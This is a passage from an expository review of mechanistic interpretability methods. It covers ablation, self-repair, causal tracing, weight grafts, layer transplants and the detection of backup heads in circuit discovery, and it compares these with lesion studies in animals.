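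The threshold did not hold up when Khemais tested all 39 possible ablations in the five networks. Nine broke the rule, and seven fell in the supposedly empty gap. Larger errors still went with worse predictions (a rank correlation of −0.83), and the same pattern appeared in a smaller network trained on another task. A looser version of the two conditions, which allows for small departures, guaranteed a collapse in only 10% of cases, although the predicted collapse occurred in 44.5%. The theory therefore explains well how an ablation can mislead, but it does not yet predict well what a particular ablation will do.

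Khemais tested the ideas on a larger model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, in *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* (2026). For each of five pairs of names, Khemais used patching to identify six components that helped the model work out who received an object. Zeroing all six reduced the score difference between the two matched sentences to 17–40% of its original size in four cases, but only to 76% in the fifth. The measured effects of patching and zeroing the same components differed in all five cases, by 0.22 to 0.85 on a scale where 1 means that patching fully restored the original score. Khemais calls the result mixed. It is only a loose test, because the theory doesn't predict how large those differences should be.

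### A skill that survived the loss of a brain area

Suddenly silencing a brain area can disrupt a skill that animals keep when the same area is destroyed. Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (2015), in *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*, trained rats to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart. Injecting muscimol, a drug that silences neurons, into the rats' motor cortex severely disrupted the skill, which would usually be taken as evidence that the skill depends on motor cortex. But rats whose motor cortex the researchers had permanently destroyed could still perform it when tested 5 to 10 days later.

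One rat went through both procedures by chance, according to Scientific American's *Brain Manipulation Studies May Produce Spurious Links to Behavior*. Bence Ölveczky, who led the research, accidentally damaged the rat's motor cortex during an injection and decided to destroy the area completely. Ten days later, with no practice in between, the rat pressed the lever as well as before.

Otchy and colleagues traced the cause in zebra finches, whose song circuits are better understood. An area called Nif excites another area, HVC, which is thought to generate the timing of the song. When the researchers silenced Nif with muscimol, adult birds produced something like the unstructured babbling of young birds. When they destroyed Nif, the birds resumed singing two days later, and their songs were already close to normal.

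To see what happened in between, they destroyed Nif on one side of the brain while recording from HVC. HVC's background activity dropped sharply and then recovered over several hours, and the song had returned to its earlier form by the second day. In a computer model of HVC, removing the input from Nif left many neurons unable to fire, and the sequence that produces the song often stopped early. When the simulated neurons could adjust their own excitability, the sequence recovered without input from Nif.

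HVC could produce the song without the information from Nif, but only after adjusting to the lower level of input. In the additive model, suddenly silencing Nif removed a level of input that HVC depended on. Anderson and Sternberg would call Nif's contribution permissive.

Recovery after damage doesn't always mean that the lost area was uninvolved. As *Dissociating instructive from permissive roles of brain circuits* points out, another area may have compensated. *Methods matter* describes a likely case in primates, where two structures can each trigger eye movements. Permanently destroying either one impairs the movements only briefly, but the impairment persists if both are destroyed. Otchy and colleagues have strong evidence against relearning, because the animals recovered their own individual movements and songs without practice. But they identified the mechanism of recovery only in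 the birds.

An ablated language model is comparable to an animal just after the injection, because its weights are fixed and its later layers never adjust to the missing input. Some models partly offset the loss within a single run, which is called self-repair, but this differs from the gradual recovery seen in HVC. A collapse in a frozen model may therefore be the kind of effect that would have disappeared in a brain. The animal experiments can't establish how often this happens in transformers, which have no ongoing background activity to disrupt.

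Replacing a component's output with its mean or with an optimal constant partly substitutes for recovery. It brings the later layers' input closer to a level they can use, but doesn't restore the information. A closer equivalent would be to train the rest of the damaged model briefly so that it can make small adjustments. The training text would contain no arithmetic, just as the rats had no lever to practice on. If arithmetic then returned, the ablated component probably wasn't performing it, whereas a lasting loss would be harder to attribute to unfamiliar input.

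### Matching the method to the question

Researchers who use zero or mean ablation can reply that each method answers a different legitimate question. Zero ablation tests what happens when heads contribute nothing, which someone needs to know if they want to shrink a model by deleting heads. It also suits someone trying to rebuild a behavior from a few components, because the rebuilt system needs even a component that only supplies a constant. Mean ablation tests whether the variation in a component's output matters. Resampling tests whether it matters that the output came from this input rather than another typical one. Counterfactual ablation is narrower still and can test, for example, whether a component carries information about the names in a sentence.

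This reply is correct, so a component's importance depends on the question being asked. Li and Janson argue that optimal ablation is the natural choice for measuring how well the model could have done without the component's information. Their proof supports that, but it doesn't make zero ablation wrong for someone who is deleting heads.

None of these methods can distinguish a head that fetches a number from one that adds, since removing either would cause damage under all of them. Using several methods can still rule out some mistakes. If zero-ablating a head causes a collapse but mean-ablating it does almost no damage, the model depends on the head's average output but makes little use of how that output varies. Such a head can't be computing the answers to different sums, since its output would have to change with the sum.

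## Whether improving a behavior is better evidence than breaking it

A researcher who distrusts collapses as evidence might look for interventions that make a model better at a task. Accidental improvements should be rarer than accidental harm, so an improvement might seem like stronger evidence that the researcher has found the right component.

As with a collapse, the strength of the evidence from an improvement depends on how likely the result would be if the capability were somewhere else. That likelihood depends on how the researcher produced the improvement. They might have removed a component that was interfering with the behavior, corrupted the input and then restored a correct activation, trained an edit at one location until the behavior improved, or transplanted part of a model that has the skill into one that lacks it.

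### Removing a component

Nguyen and colleagues ran their two-stage search for heads whose removal improves performance on a task on three models with about 3 billion weights each. They did not train the models further after removing the heads. The scores below, in percent, are from the held-out questions. BoolQ consists of yes-or-no questions about short passages.

| Task | SmolLM3, before and after | Qwen2.5-3B, before and after | Llama-3.2-3B, before and after |
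|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 70.4, 83.5 | 89.5, 90.9 | 68.0, 74.3 |
| BoolQ | 82.6, 84.9 | 80.2, 82.4 | 78.7, 81.3 |
| HellaSwag | 75.8, 77.1 | 75.0, 76.7 | 71.6, 73.8 |
| MBPP | 50.4, 52.0 | 60.4, 62.2 | 47.8, 53.0 |

SmolLM3's 13-point gain in arithmetic is by far the largest, and nine of the twelve gains are between 1 and 3 points. Some of the small ones could be luck, since a 1.6-point gain on MBPP is only eight of its 500 test problems. But luck doesn't explain the whole table, because if gains and losses were equally likely and independent, all twelve results would be gains about once in 4,000 times.

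To explain how successful training could leave such heads in a model, Nguyen and colleagues analyzed a small network with three heads and two tasks. The inputs are signals $U$, $V$ and $W$, each randomly $+1$ or $-1$. In task A, the network receives $U$ and $V$ and should answer $bV$. In task B, it receives $U$ and $W$ and should answer $aU + cW$. The network has to use the same coefficient for $U$ in both tasks, but task A requires that coefficient to be 0 and task B requires it to be $a$.

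Call that coefficient $w$. If the network handles $V$ and $W$ correctly, its average squared errors on the two tasks are

$$R_A = w^2, \qquad R_B = (w - a)^2$$

Training on both tasks equally minimizes the sum, which happens at $w = a/2$. Each task then has an error of $(a/2)^2$. Deleting the head that carries $U$ sets $w$ to 0, so that

$$R_A:\; \left(\tfrac{a}{2}\right)^2 \to 0, \qquad R_B:\; \left(\tfrac{a}{2}\right)^2 \to a^2 = 4\left(\tfrac{a}{2}\right)^2$$

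Task A's error falls by $(a/2)^2$, and task B's rises by three times as much. If $a = 2$, task A's error falls from 1 to 0 and task B's rises from 1 to 4.

The deletion helps task A only if the head that carries $U$ doesn't also carry $V$. Nguyen and colleagues prove that if the initial weights are small enough, training concentrates each signal in a single head, which is equally likely to be any of the three. The probability that the head with $U$ carries neither of the other two signals is therefore $\tfrac{2}{3} \times \tfrac{2}{3} = \tfrac{4}{9}$.

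After the deletion, the network does task A perfectly, but the deleted head never carried anything task A needs. Task A depends on the head that carries $V$, which is still in place. The improvement therefore locates a source of interference with task A, and the deleted head that caused it is part of how the network does task B. A researcher who called the deleted head a suppressor of task A would be making the mistake Gregory described with his howling radio.

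If removing a component improves a model's score, that is, if anything, evidence that the capability is elsewhere, because removing the component that implements it should lower the score. There could be exceptions, such as an attention head that contributes a little to arithmetic but interferes with it more.

The small network is highly simplified, and Nguyen and colleagues don't claim that it explains the gains in the three language models. But earlier cases they cite fit the interference account. Removing heads in which languages interfere with one another can improve a multilingual model's performance in one language, and removing certain heads can help when a model's stored knowledge conflicts with the text in its context. The account is easy to check because it predicts that a model with improved arithmetic will have become worse at something else.

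### Restoring a clean activation

Causal tracing is the best-known test that restores a correct activation. Li and Janson used a version of it when they hid the subject of a prompt and restored some of the original outputs. In the usual version, random noise hides the subject. With the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of", for example, noise lowers the probability of "Seattle" from 92.3% to 0.1%. The researcher then copies one activation, $v$, from the clean run into the noisy one and measures how much of the lost probability returns:

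$$\text{effect}(v) = p(\text{Seattle} \mid \text{noise},\, v) - p(\text{Seattle} \mid \text{noise})$$

This test is hard to pass by accident. Many kinds of damage can make a model stop answering "Seattle", but a vector with no information about the Space Needle is unlikely to restore that answer. The vector also comes from the model itself, so the researcher chooses only where to put it.

Zero ablation can make a component look important even if it only supplies the same constant on every input. Restoration also excludes these components, because their activations are the same in the clean and noisy runs, so restoring them changes nothing.

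Restoration shows that an activation carries enough information for the rest of the model to answer. That information could be only the subject's identity. For example, restoring the original word vectors for "Space Needle" would bring the answer back completely, but it would not show that those vectors store the Space Needle's location. In the invented network, restoring the output of P, which reads the numbers, would likewise restore the sum.

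Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) asked in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* whether causal tracing identifies the best place to change a fact. They used GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, and 652 facts that it already completed correctly. For each fact, they measured the tracing effect at different layers. They then used an editing method called ROME to insert a false answer, such as that the Autonomous University of Madrid is in Sweden. ROME makes a small change to one weight matrix in the MLP of a chosen layer.

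Tracing effects barely predicted editing success, although layers with large effects should be the easiest to edit if editing works best where the model stores a fact. At layer 6, ROME's default, the correlation between tracing effect and editing success was slightly negative (−0.13), and it was near zero at most other layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing effect for the particular fact raised that to 94.8%.

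Part of the reason is that ROME almost always worked. Its average success was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to predict. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. In these tests, tracing explained at most 3.2% more of the variation than the layer did. It explained the most when the edit had to make the model give the right answer despite a noisy subject, which is nearly what tracing does. Replacing tracing with a knockout method that sets activations to zero led to the same conclusion.

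Hase and colleagues suggest that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." They conclude that tracing shows where a model carries information during a run, while editing shows where a change would be effective. That seems right, and it weakens editing more than tracing as evidence of location, because an edit that works nearly everywhere can't show where the fact was stored.

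### Training an edit at a chosen location

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, tested how much evidence a successful edit provides that a behavior is localized where the edit was made. They started from an existing method for making Alpaca-7B more truthful. The method trains a probe on each of the model's 1,024 attention heads to distinguish true answers from false ones, and picks the 16 heads with the most accurate probes. It then adds a vector to each chosen head's output that points from the head's average activation for false answers towards its average for true ones.

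Wang and Veitch applied the same kind of edit to 16 sets of 16 random heads, and editing the chosen heads worked far better ($p = 1.6 \times 10^{-8}$), so the method appeared to pass a random control. Many researchers would take this as good evidence that truthfulness is located in the chosen heads.

But the comparison was unfair, because the method uses the same activations to choose the heads and to construct the edit. If a head's activations barely distinguish true answers from false ones, the method computes a poor edit for it. The random heads might have failed because of their poor edits rather than their location.

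Wang and Veitch therefore trained the best edit they could find for each set of heads. They used pairs of true and false answers to the same question and adjusted the edit to make the true answer more likely relative to the false one. In each layer, the edit changes the residual stream from $r$ to

$$r' = r + \langle a, o \rangle \sum_{h \in S} W_h b_h$$

where $o$ contains the outputs of all 32 heads in the layer, $W_h$ is the matrix that writes head $h$'s output into the stream, and $S$ is the set of heads being edited. Training sets the values of $a$ and $b_h$. The vector $b_h$ determines what the edit adds through head $h$, and $\langle a, o \rangle$, a weighted sum of the heads' outputs, determines how strongly.

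The trained edit at the 16 chosen heads improved the model about as much as fine-tuning that wasn't restricted to particular heads. It often worked just as well at random sets of heads. The earlier advantage of the chosen heads had come from how the original method constructs its edits.

Sixteen heads might give training too much flexibility, so Wang and Veitch also tried single heads. They picked 24 at random, and five of these each matched full fine-tuning on their own. None of the five had an accurate probe. If the same proportion held throughout the model, about 200 of its 1,024 heads would work equally well, though a sample of 24 is also compatible with 100 or 400.

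By these figures, even if a head that encoded truthfulness always passed the test, it would be only about five times as likely to pass as a random head. In the earlier knockout calculation, a collapse was 45 times as likely for a head that mattered as for an irrelevant one. The 45 was only illustrative, but this rough comparison shows how a trained edit could be weaker evidence than a knockout, even for the modest claim that a head matters.

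A single-head edit is also less local than it sounds. It writes through one head, using the 128 trained numbers in $b_h$, but the weighted sum $\langle a, o \rangle$ reads from all 32 heads in the layer, using the 4,096 trained numbers in $a$. The edit can therefore respond to information that the edited head doesn't carry.

A defender of localization could object that truthfulness is unusually easy to improve because it is partly a tendency. A model that already encodes the true answers might only need to be steered towards giving them. A random head might be much less useful for producing a skill such as arithmetic, which requires a particular computation. Wang and Veitch tested one behavior in one model, so their experiment can't rule this out.

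*On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* offers some evidence on this question. Its experiments compared LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that trains a small addition to each weight matrix, with a much simpler method that adds one constant vector per layer. Across 18 models and 17 tests of knowledge and reasoning, average accuracy was 62.0% before adaptation, 74.5% with LoRA and 74.6% with the constant vectors. The vectors are the same for every question, so they can't compute the answers. The unmodified parts of the model must do any processing that depends on the question.

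An edit can therefore improve performance on knowledge and reasoning tasks without containing the computation, but this depends on whether the model already has what the task requires. In a related experiment, the researchers trained a LoRA adaptation and then kept only the part of its effect that was the same for all inputs. This kept 92% of the improvement on simple transformations, such as returning the last word of the input, but 74% when the task was an arbitrary cipher or lookup table, which the model could have learned only from the adaptation data. Successful edits should be better evidence of location for skills that a model has to learn from scratch.

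### Patches that act through a dormant pathway

Training can also produce an improvement through a dormant route, as in the earlier example of a patch and three internal values. Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, studied this problem in activation patching. Their patches copied only a component's value along one direction, rather than its whole activation, because models often seem to represent a piece of information as a direction. A researcher can use training to find the direction whose patch has the largest effect.

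As a numerical example of such a patch, suppose two of the three values are inside an MLP. Later layers ignore one of them, which is $+1$ on sentence A and $-1$ on sentence B. The other is dormant and is 0 on both sentences. The third value, which the model really uses, bypasses the MLP and is $+1$ on A and $-1$ on B. The output is the third value plus twice the dormant one, so it is also $+1$ on A and $-1$ on B.

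Copying the whole MLP activation from A into B changes only the ignored value, and the output remains $-1$. Now suppose the researcher patches only along the direction halfway between the MLP's two values, $v = (1,1)/\sqrt{2}$. The activations are $(1,0)$ on A and $(-1,0)$ on B, so the patched activation on B is

$$(-1,0) + \big[v \cdot (1,0) - v \cdot (-1,0)\big]\,v = (-1,0) + (1,1) = (0,1)$$

The dormant value is now 1, and the output is $-1 + 2 = +1$, the answer for A. The patch succeeded without changing the model's usual signal, because the ignored value differed between the sentences and the chosen direction turned that difference into a change in the dormant value.

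Makelov and colleagues found this pattern in GPT-2 small on the task of identifying who receives an object. They patched between sentences that differed only in the order of the names and measured the percentage by which this reduced the right name's score advantage over the wrong one. A reduction above 100% means that the wrong name scored higher.

| What they patched | Preference removed |
|---|---|
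| One direction in the layer 8 MLP | 46.7% |
| The same direction without the part that later layers ignore | 13.5% |
| The whole layer 8 MLP | −8% |
| One direction in the residual stream | 140.7% |
| The same direction without the part that later layers ignore | 127.5% |
| The whole residual stream at that point | 123.6% |

The direction in the MLP seemed to carry information about the order of the names, but patching the whole MLP slightly strengthened the model's preference for the right name. An effective direction existed even after the MLP's weights were replaced with random ones, so the effect didn't require the MLP to have learned anything about names. By contrast, the direction in the residual stream passed the same checks, and earlier research had identified heads that write this information into the stream and heads that read it.

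Makelov and colleagues found the same illusion when they swapped facts in the larger GPT-2 XL. They prove that for any patch along one direction in an MLP, a small weight edit of the kind ROME makes can give the MLP the same output at the patched word. In tests, making the edit permanent gave nearly the same predictions as the patch. An edit can therefore change a fact by activating a dormant pathway in a layer that never stored it, which helps explain the findings of Hase and colleagues.

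Researchers can check for the illusion by patching the whole component as well as the direction, and by removing the part of the direction that later layers ignore. Makelov and colleagues also recommend patching the residual stream, which a signal can't bypass. This is good advice, but it is less precise about location, because a direction in the residual stream shows what information is available at a given depth, and the researcher still has to find which components wrote it.

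### Transplanting part of a model

A transplant is a harder test to pass because the researcher copies the values for the edit from a model that already has the skill (the donor) into one that lacks it (the host), rather than training new ones.

A researcher can transplant either a component's output or its weights. In the invented network, copying an adder's output from the sum 3 + 4 provides only the answer 7, whereas copying the adder provides a way to add other numbers. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) makes this distinction in a study of how one attention head develops during training. Copying the trained head's output into an early version of the model tests whether that output is enough for a particular prompt. Copying the head's weights tests whether what the head has learned is enough, because the early model must compute a new output from its own activations. The transplanted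 weights changed the early model's preference from the wrong answer to the right one at every checkpoint tested from the low point of its training.

Panigrahi, Saunshi and colleagues (2023), in *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models*, transplanted individual weights. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, an older language model, on tasks such as judging whether a film review is positive. They then looked for a small set of weights that would give the skill to the original model. If $\theta_{\text{pre}}$ and $\theta_{\text{ft}}$ are the weights before and after fine-tuning, the grafted model has weights

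$$\theta = \gamma \odot \theta_{\text{ft}} + (1 - \gamma) \odot \theta_{\text{pre}}$$

where $\gamma$ is a list of ones and zeros that marks which weights to transplant, and $\odot$ multiplies the lists entry by entry. They trained $\gamma$ to make the grafted model do well on the task.

Grafting fewer than 8,500 weights, or 0.01% of the model, recovered at least 95% of the fine-tuned model's accuracy on every task when training data were plentiful. On film reviews, the fine-tuned model scored 92.3% and the grafted model 92.4%. The 95% figure somewhat overstates the recovery, because a model can get some answers right by guessing. On QNLI, which asks whether a sentence answers a question, guessing would score about 50%. The grafted model scored 84.7% and the fine-tuned model 88.0%, so the graft recovered about 91% of the improvement over guessing.

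Transplanting the same number of random weights worked much worse, as did transplanting the weights that had changed most during fine-tuning. Panigrahi and colleagues also fine-tuned one model on eight tasks at once and looked for a separate set of weights for each. The sets barely overlapped, and each helped mainly with its own task and closely related ones. This is much better evidence of specificity than a single successful graft.

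Wang and Veitch's experiment shows a weakness in the random control. Panigrahi and colleagues optimized the successful set of weights, but not the random sets. A stricter control would exclude the successful set and repeat the whole search. If the search found another 8,500 weights that worked equally well, the first set would be only one of several sufficient locations.

Whether a small graft existed depended on how they had trained the donor. When they fine-tuned on a single task with AdamW, another common training algorithm, no comparably small set of weights worked well. Small grafts became possible again when they penalized the total change in the weights during fine-tuning. The task was the same each time, so whether the skill had a small location depended on the training method as much as on the skill itself.

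A successful graft locates something narrower than the whole skill. RoBERTa could already process English before fine-tuning, and the transplanted weights relied on all of that ability. They contained enough of the difference between a model that does the task and one that doesn't for the graft to work. The experiments with constant vectors suggest that this difference may be mostly a push towards using an ability the host already has.

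### Transplants between reasoning models

Lee, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran a more recent test with whole layers in *Transferring an analysis of human brain organization to language models*. They used six sets of models with 3 to 14 billion weights, each set containing a base model, a version trained to follow instructions and a version trained to reason. They found the run of neighboring layers where the internal organization of the base and reasoning models differed most. They then copied all the weights in those layers from the reasoning model into the instruction-following one, with no further training.

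The location came from this comparison of activations, not from a search for the highest-scoring graft, which avoids much of the selection problem in the work on RoBERTa. On average, the grafts raised accuracy by 3.2 percentage points on 87 competition-style mathematics problems, and by 4.2 and 5.1 points on two sets of 30 harder problems.

To test whether position mattered, Lee and colleagues compared each graft with grafts of the same width elsewhere in the model. The chosen region did better than the average of the other positions in all 18 pairings of a model and a test. Grafts that didn't overlap the chosen region lowered accuracy on average, and the benefit increased with overlap. Grafts in the chosen region preserved 91.9% of the answers that the host already had right, compared with 82.2% for grafts that didn't overlap it.

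They had used the 87 problems to find the regions, so they also tested the grafts on 413 others from the same collection. Accuracy rose in five of the six hosts, by 0.7 to 3.6 points. The gains are modest, but the position controls make it hard to attribute them to copying just any part of a reasoning model.

It is less clear what the grafts transferred. Reasoning models tend to write longer solutions, and the grafted models did too, which could explain some of the improvement. When Lee and colleagues made five of the original hosts keep writing, two did better on the 87 problems than with the graft. Longer writing explained less on the harder problems, where the graft did better than forced writing in four of the five. Some grafted models also solved problems that neither the host nor the donor had solved. In one case, accuracy on the 413 problems rose even though the donor scored lower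 than the host. These results are hard to explain if the layers simply contain the donor's ability, and suggest that much of the benefit depends on how the new layers work with the rest of the host.

Lee and colleagues also replaced layers 13 to 18 of a general model with those of a medical model developed from it. The general model's score on medical exam questions rose from 63.2% to 69.6%. The medical model scored 73.0%, so the six layers accounted for about two-thirds of the difference. They then put the general model's layers into the medical model. If the medical skill depended on these layers, the medical model's score should have fallen, but it rose by 0.9 points, a change too small to distinguish from zero.

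The same six layers were therefore enough to transfer much of the skill but were not necessary for it in the medical model. A researcher who relied on the replacement test would have dismissed them, and one who relied on the transplant might have concluded that medical knowledge was located there. Medical training probably changed many layers in overlapping ways, so the others were enough without these six. Transplanting other groups of six layers would test this.

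### Which improvements are the best evidence

The four interventions differ most in how much the researcher can adjust. An improvement is stronger evidence when few interventions could have produced it, and each value the researcher can adjust increases the number that could.

| Intervention | What the researcher can choose | How it could succeed with the capability elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Transplant | Which part of the donor to copy | The host already has the skill and needs only a push or a missing input |
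| Restoration | Where to copy the activation | The activation carries the input to the computation |
| Removal | Which few components to delete | The component interfered with the task |
| Trained edit | The location and often thousands of values | The edit steers an ability located elsewhere, or activates a dormant pathway |

Transplants are the best evidence of the four if the researcher chooses the region without searching for the best score and compares it with other regions of the same size. Their advantage shrinks if the search for what to transplant is as flexible as the one on RoBERTa.

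Restoring a behavior is stronger evidence than an ordinary knockout that a component carries relevant information, because restoration requires the right content. But it is no better for telling whether the component fetches a number or does the addition.

A gain from removing a component is worse evidence than a specific collapse for the claim that the component carries a capability, because the gain is evidence against that claim. It is still useful for finding interference, and it may be useful to developers who care about only one task.

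Trained edits are the weakest kind of positive evidence. Improving a behavior is usually better evidence than breaking it because improvements are rarer, but training searches for these rare improvements and finds them in many places. Even without training, improvements may be weaker evidence in large models, since Gan and Isola found that random changes to the weights improve a given task more often as models grow. A fair control would train equally flexible edits at random locations and report how many work. If only the edit at the proposed location worked, it would be much better evidence.

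For arithmetic, the most informative transplant would use a host that can repeat two numbers and pick the larger but can't add them. Transplanting components that only fetch numbers should make little difference, because the host can already fetch them. If transplanting a few MLP layers made the host add correctly on new problems, and transplanting layers from other positions didn't, it would be reasonable to conclude that the layers that worked contain at least part of the computation.

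## Circuit discovery and components that compensate for a loss

If some heads fetch the numbers in a sum and other parts of the model add them, an explanation of how the model does arithmetic has to include all of these parts and the connections between them. Researchers call such a set of connected parts a circuit. They treat the model as a graph whose nodes are heads, MLPs or neurons and whose edges carry one node's output to another. A circuit is a part of this graph that runs from input to output and carries out a particular behavior. Mechanisms can also be described in other ways, and Barez and colleagues point to studies from the 1990s that described recurrent networks as finite-state machines.

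The basic test of a circuit is a test of sufficiency: researchers knock out everything else and check whether the circuit still works.

### The indirect-object circuit

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) presents the most studied circuit in a language model. The circuit explains how GPT-2 small performs the indirect-object task, for example by completing "When Mary and John went to the park, John handed a ball to" with "Mary". The intact model scores the right name above the wrong one in 99.3% of such sentences, by 3.56 points on average.

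The circuit contains 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. Some detect that "John" has appeared twice. Others carry this signal to the end of the sentence, where it keeps the three "name mover" heads from attending to "John". The name movers attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output.

Wang and colleagues found the heads by working backward from the output, patching one route at a time. They also gathered evidence about individual heads' roles, which a knockout can't provide, by applying a head's weights directly to a name. With a name mover's weights, that name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

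Their account leaves out the MLPs, which they kept switched on throughout. GPT-2 small can't do the task if all the MLPs after the first layer are missing, so the 26 heads are at most the attention part of the mechanism.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues proposed three tests. Let $F(X)$ be the average amount by which the right name outscores the wrong one when only the nodes in $X$ are working, where $M$ is the whole model and $C$ is the circuit.

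A circuit is faithful if it does the task about as well as the whole model:

$$|F(M) - F(C)| \text{ is small}$$

It is complete if it also responds to damage as the model does. For every set $K$ of nodes in the circuit,

$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)| \text{ is small}$$

It is minimal if it has no superfluous nodes. For every node $v$ in the circuit, there must be some set $K$ of other circuit nodes for which

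$$|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)| \text{ is large}$$

The invented network with two duplicate adders shows why faithfulness isn't enough. P reads the numbers, A1 and A2 each add them, G rescales the output, and S classifies sentiment.

| Proposed circuit for addition | Faithful | Complete | Minimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| P, A1, G | Yes | No: without A1 this circuit fails, but the network still adds | Yes |
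| P, A1, A2, G | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| P, A1, A2, G, S | Yes | Yes | No: S does nothing for addition |

The definition of minimality includes the set K to account for parts like A2. Removing A2 alone never matters, but removing it after A1 matters a great deal.

All three tests use knockouts, though not of the same parts:

| Test | What researchers knock out | Result that favors the circuit |
|---|---|---|
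| Ordinary knockout | The circuit | The behavior disappears |
| Faithfulness | Everything outside the circuit | The behavior survives |
| Completeness | Part of the circuit, first in the whole model and then with everything outside the circuit also off | Performance is the same both times |
| Minimality | One node, with everything outside the circuit off and sometimes other circuit nodes too | Performance changes |

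The ordinary knockout is the one case of the completeness test in which $K$ is the whole circuit. A set of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, so nobody can check them all.

The indirect-object circuit achieved 87% of the model's score advantage, so it is fairly faithful. It also looked complete when Wang and colleagues removed random sets of heads or whole groups of heads with the same role. But when they searched for the most damaging sets, the circuit and the model differed by as much as 3.09 points, or 87% of the model's original advantage. The circuit therefore fails the hardest version of the completeness test. Every node made some difference, although for some it was as little as 1% of the model's original advantage.

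Some of the best evidence for the circuit came from changing the input instead of ablating components. If the model finds the answer by ruling out the repeated name, then repeating the right name as well should cause errors. When Wang and colleagues added a sentence that mentioned the right name again, the model gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the added sentence mentioned the wrong name instead, the figure was 0.4%. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have thought of these sentences without knowing the circuit. Still, the model was intact, so the problems with ablation don't apply to this test.

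### Components whose loss hardly shows

When Wang and colleagues knocked out all three name movers at once, the score advantage fell by only 5% because other heads took over. The researchers picked out the eight heads with the most direct influence on the answer after the knockout and called them backup name movers.

Self-repair can therefore make a component that contributes to the model's output look unimportant, which is the opposite error from reading too much into a collapse. The name movers write the answer in the intact model, but a researcher who judged them only by the knockout might have left them out of the circuit.

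Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured how common this is. A head's direct effect is the amount that its own output adds to the score of the correct next token. Suppose a head has a direct effect of 0.5, but replacing its output lowers the token's score by only 0.2. Later parts of the model must have made up the other 0.3:

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{score} - \Delta\text{direct effect} = -0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$$

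"Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models" found that several families of models show self-repair on ordinary text, meaning that other components compensate when an attention head is ablated. This happened mostly for heads in later layers. The repair was usually incomplete, and its size varied greatly from one token to the next, even for the same head. Sometimes the model overcompensated and did better without the head.

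One cause was simple arithmetic. Before a transformer scores the tokens, it divides the final vector by a number proportional to the vector's length, a step called layer normalization. Removing a head usually shortens the vector, so the division shrinks what remains by less. If $S$ and $S'$ are the divisors before and after the ablation,

$$\Delta\text{score} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{score} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{direct effect}$$

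If the original score is 15, the direct effect is 0.5 and the ratio is 1.02, the score changes by $0.30 - 0.51 = -0.21$. The 2% change in the divisor offsets more than half of the 0.5 loss, even though no component has taken over the missing head's function. Rushing and Nanda estimate, very roughly, that normalization explains up to 30% of self-repair.

They called a second cause "anti-erasure". Some neurons in later layers partly cancel what an earlier head writes. If the head adds 1 point to a score and a neuron that responds to it subtracts 0.7, removing the head also removes the subtraction, and the score falls by only 0.3. A few neurons often accounted for much of the repair, but which neurons did so varied by prompt. For one head in a small model, no neuron ranked among the top ten contributors to the repair on more than 16% of the tokens examined.

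Rushing and Nanda thought repair posed only a limited danger to circuit research. Finding a circuit only requires deciding which components to include, and since a few components usually matter far more than the rest, partial repair seldom hides them. This argument is more reassuring for components with large effects than for those near the threshold, or for narrow tasks like this one, where the repair after losing the name movers was almost complete.

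### Finding a backup by removing what it backs up

A backup is even harder to find than the component it replaces. Suppose a backup outputs nothing while the main component works, and outputs the answer if that component fails. Removing the backup from the intact network changes nothing, so neither its output there nor its removal distinguishes it from a part that never does anything.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu et al., 2026) proves that even methods that use more than a knockout can fail to distinguish a backup component from an irrelevant one. The paper constructs one of each with the same activation and the same effect when removed, and makes the output equally sensitive to small changes in either. Any score based only on these measurements in the intact model must rate the two components equally.

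Their solution is to measure each candidate twice, first in the intact model and then with a chosen primary set already removed. If $\mathcal{E}$ is the size of the change in the model's output, the score for candidate $u$ given primary set $\mathcal{S}$ is

$$\text{growth}_u = \mathcal{E}(\text{removing } u \text{ after } \mathcal{S}) - \mathcal{E}(\text{removing } u \text{ from the intact model})$$

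In the invented network, with A1 as the primary set, the share of addition lost would be:

| Part removed | Network intact | A1 already out | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| S | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| P | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The method distinguishes the backup from the irrelevant part and from P, which is equally important before and after the loss of A1. Removing the whole primary set exposes all of a candidate's interactions with it at once, so the method needs only two measurements per candidate, however many components the set contains.

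On the indirect-object task, the primary set was the three name movers, and Gong and colleagues tested how well their method found the eight backups among 141 other heads. They scored it by the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen non-backup head, so 0.5 is chance. Their method scored 0.941, compared with 0.603 for ordinary single knockouts and 0.665 for the best method that used only the intact model. Measuring importance only after removing the name movers scored 0.758, so comparing importance before and after the removal matters. When they instead removed other sets of three heads that disrupted the model by about the same amount, the score fell to 0.40.

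These figures partly measure agreement with the original study, which also identified the backups by removing the name movers and seeing which heads gained influence. A more independent test removed the name movers and held the chosen heads at their normal outputs, so that those heads couldn't respond to the loss. The score advantage fell by a further 0.90 points when the method's top eight heads were held, 0.57 for the eight documented backups and 0.27 for random heads. The response of the selected heads therefore accounts for much of the repair.

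Adding the top eight heads to a circuit without backups reduced its incompleteness, the difference between how the circuit and the whole model respond to removing the name movers, from 0.47 to 0.24. Adding instead the heads that ranked highest on importance after the removal reduced it to 0.18, although freezing those heads caused a loss of only 0.03 points. A good completeness score on one knockout therefore doesn't guarantee that a researcher has found the heads that compensate for it.

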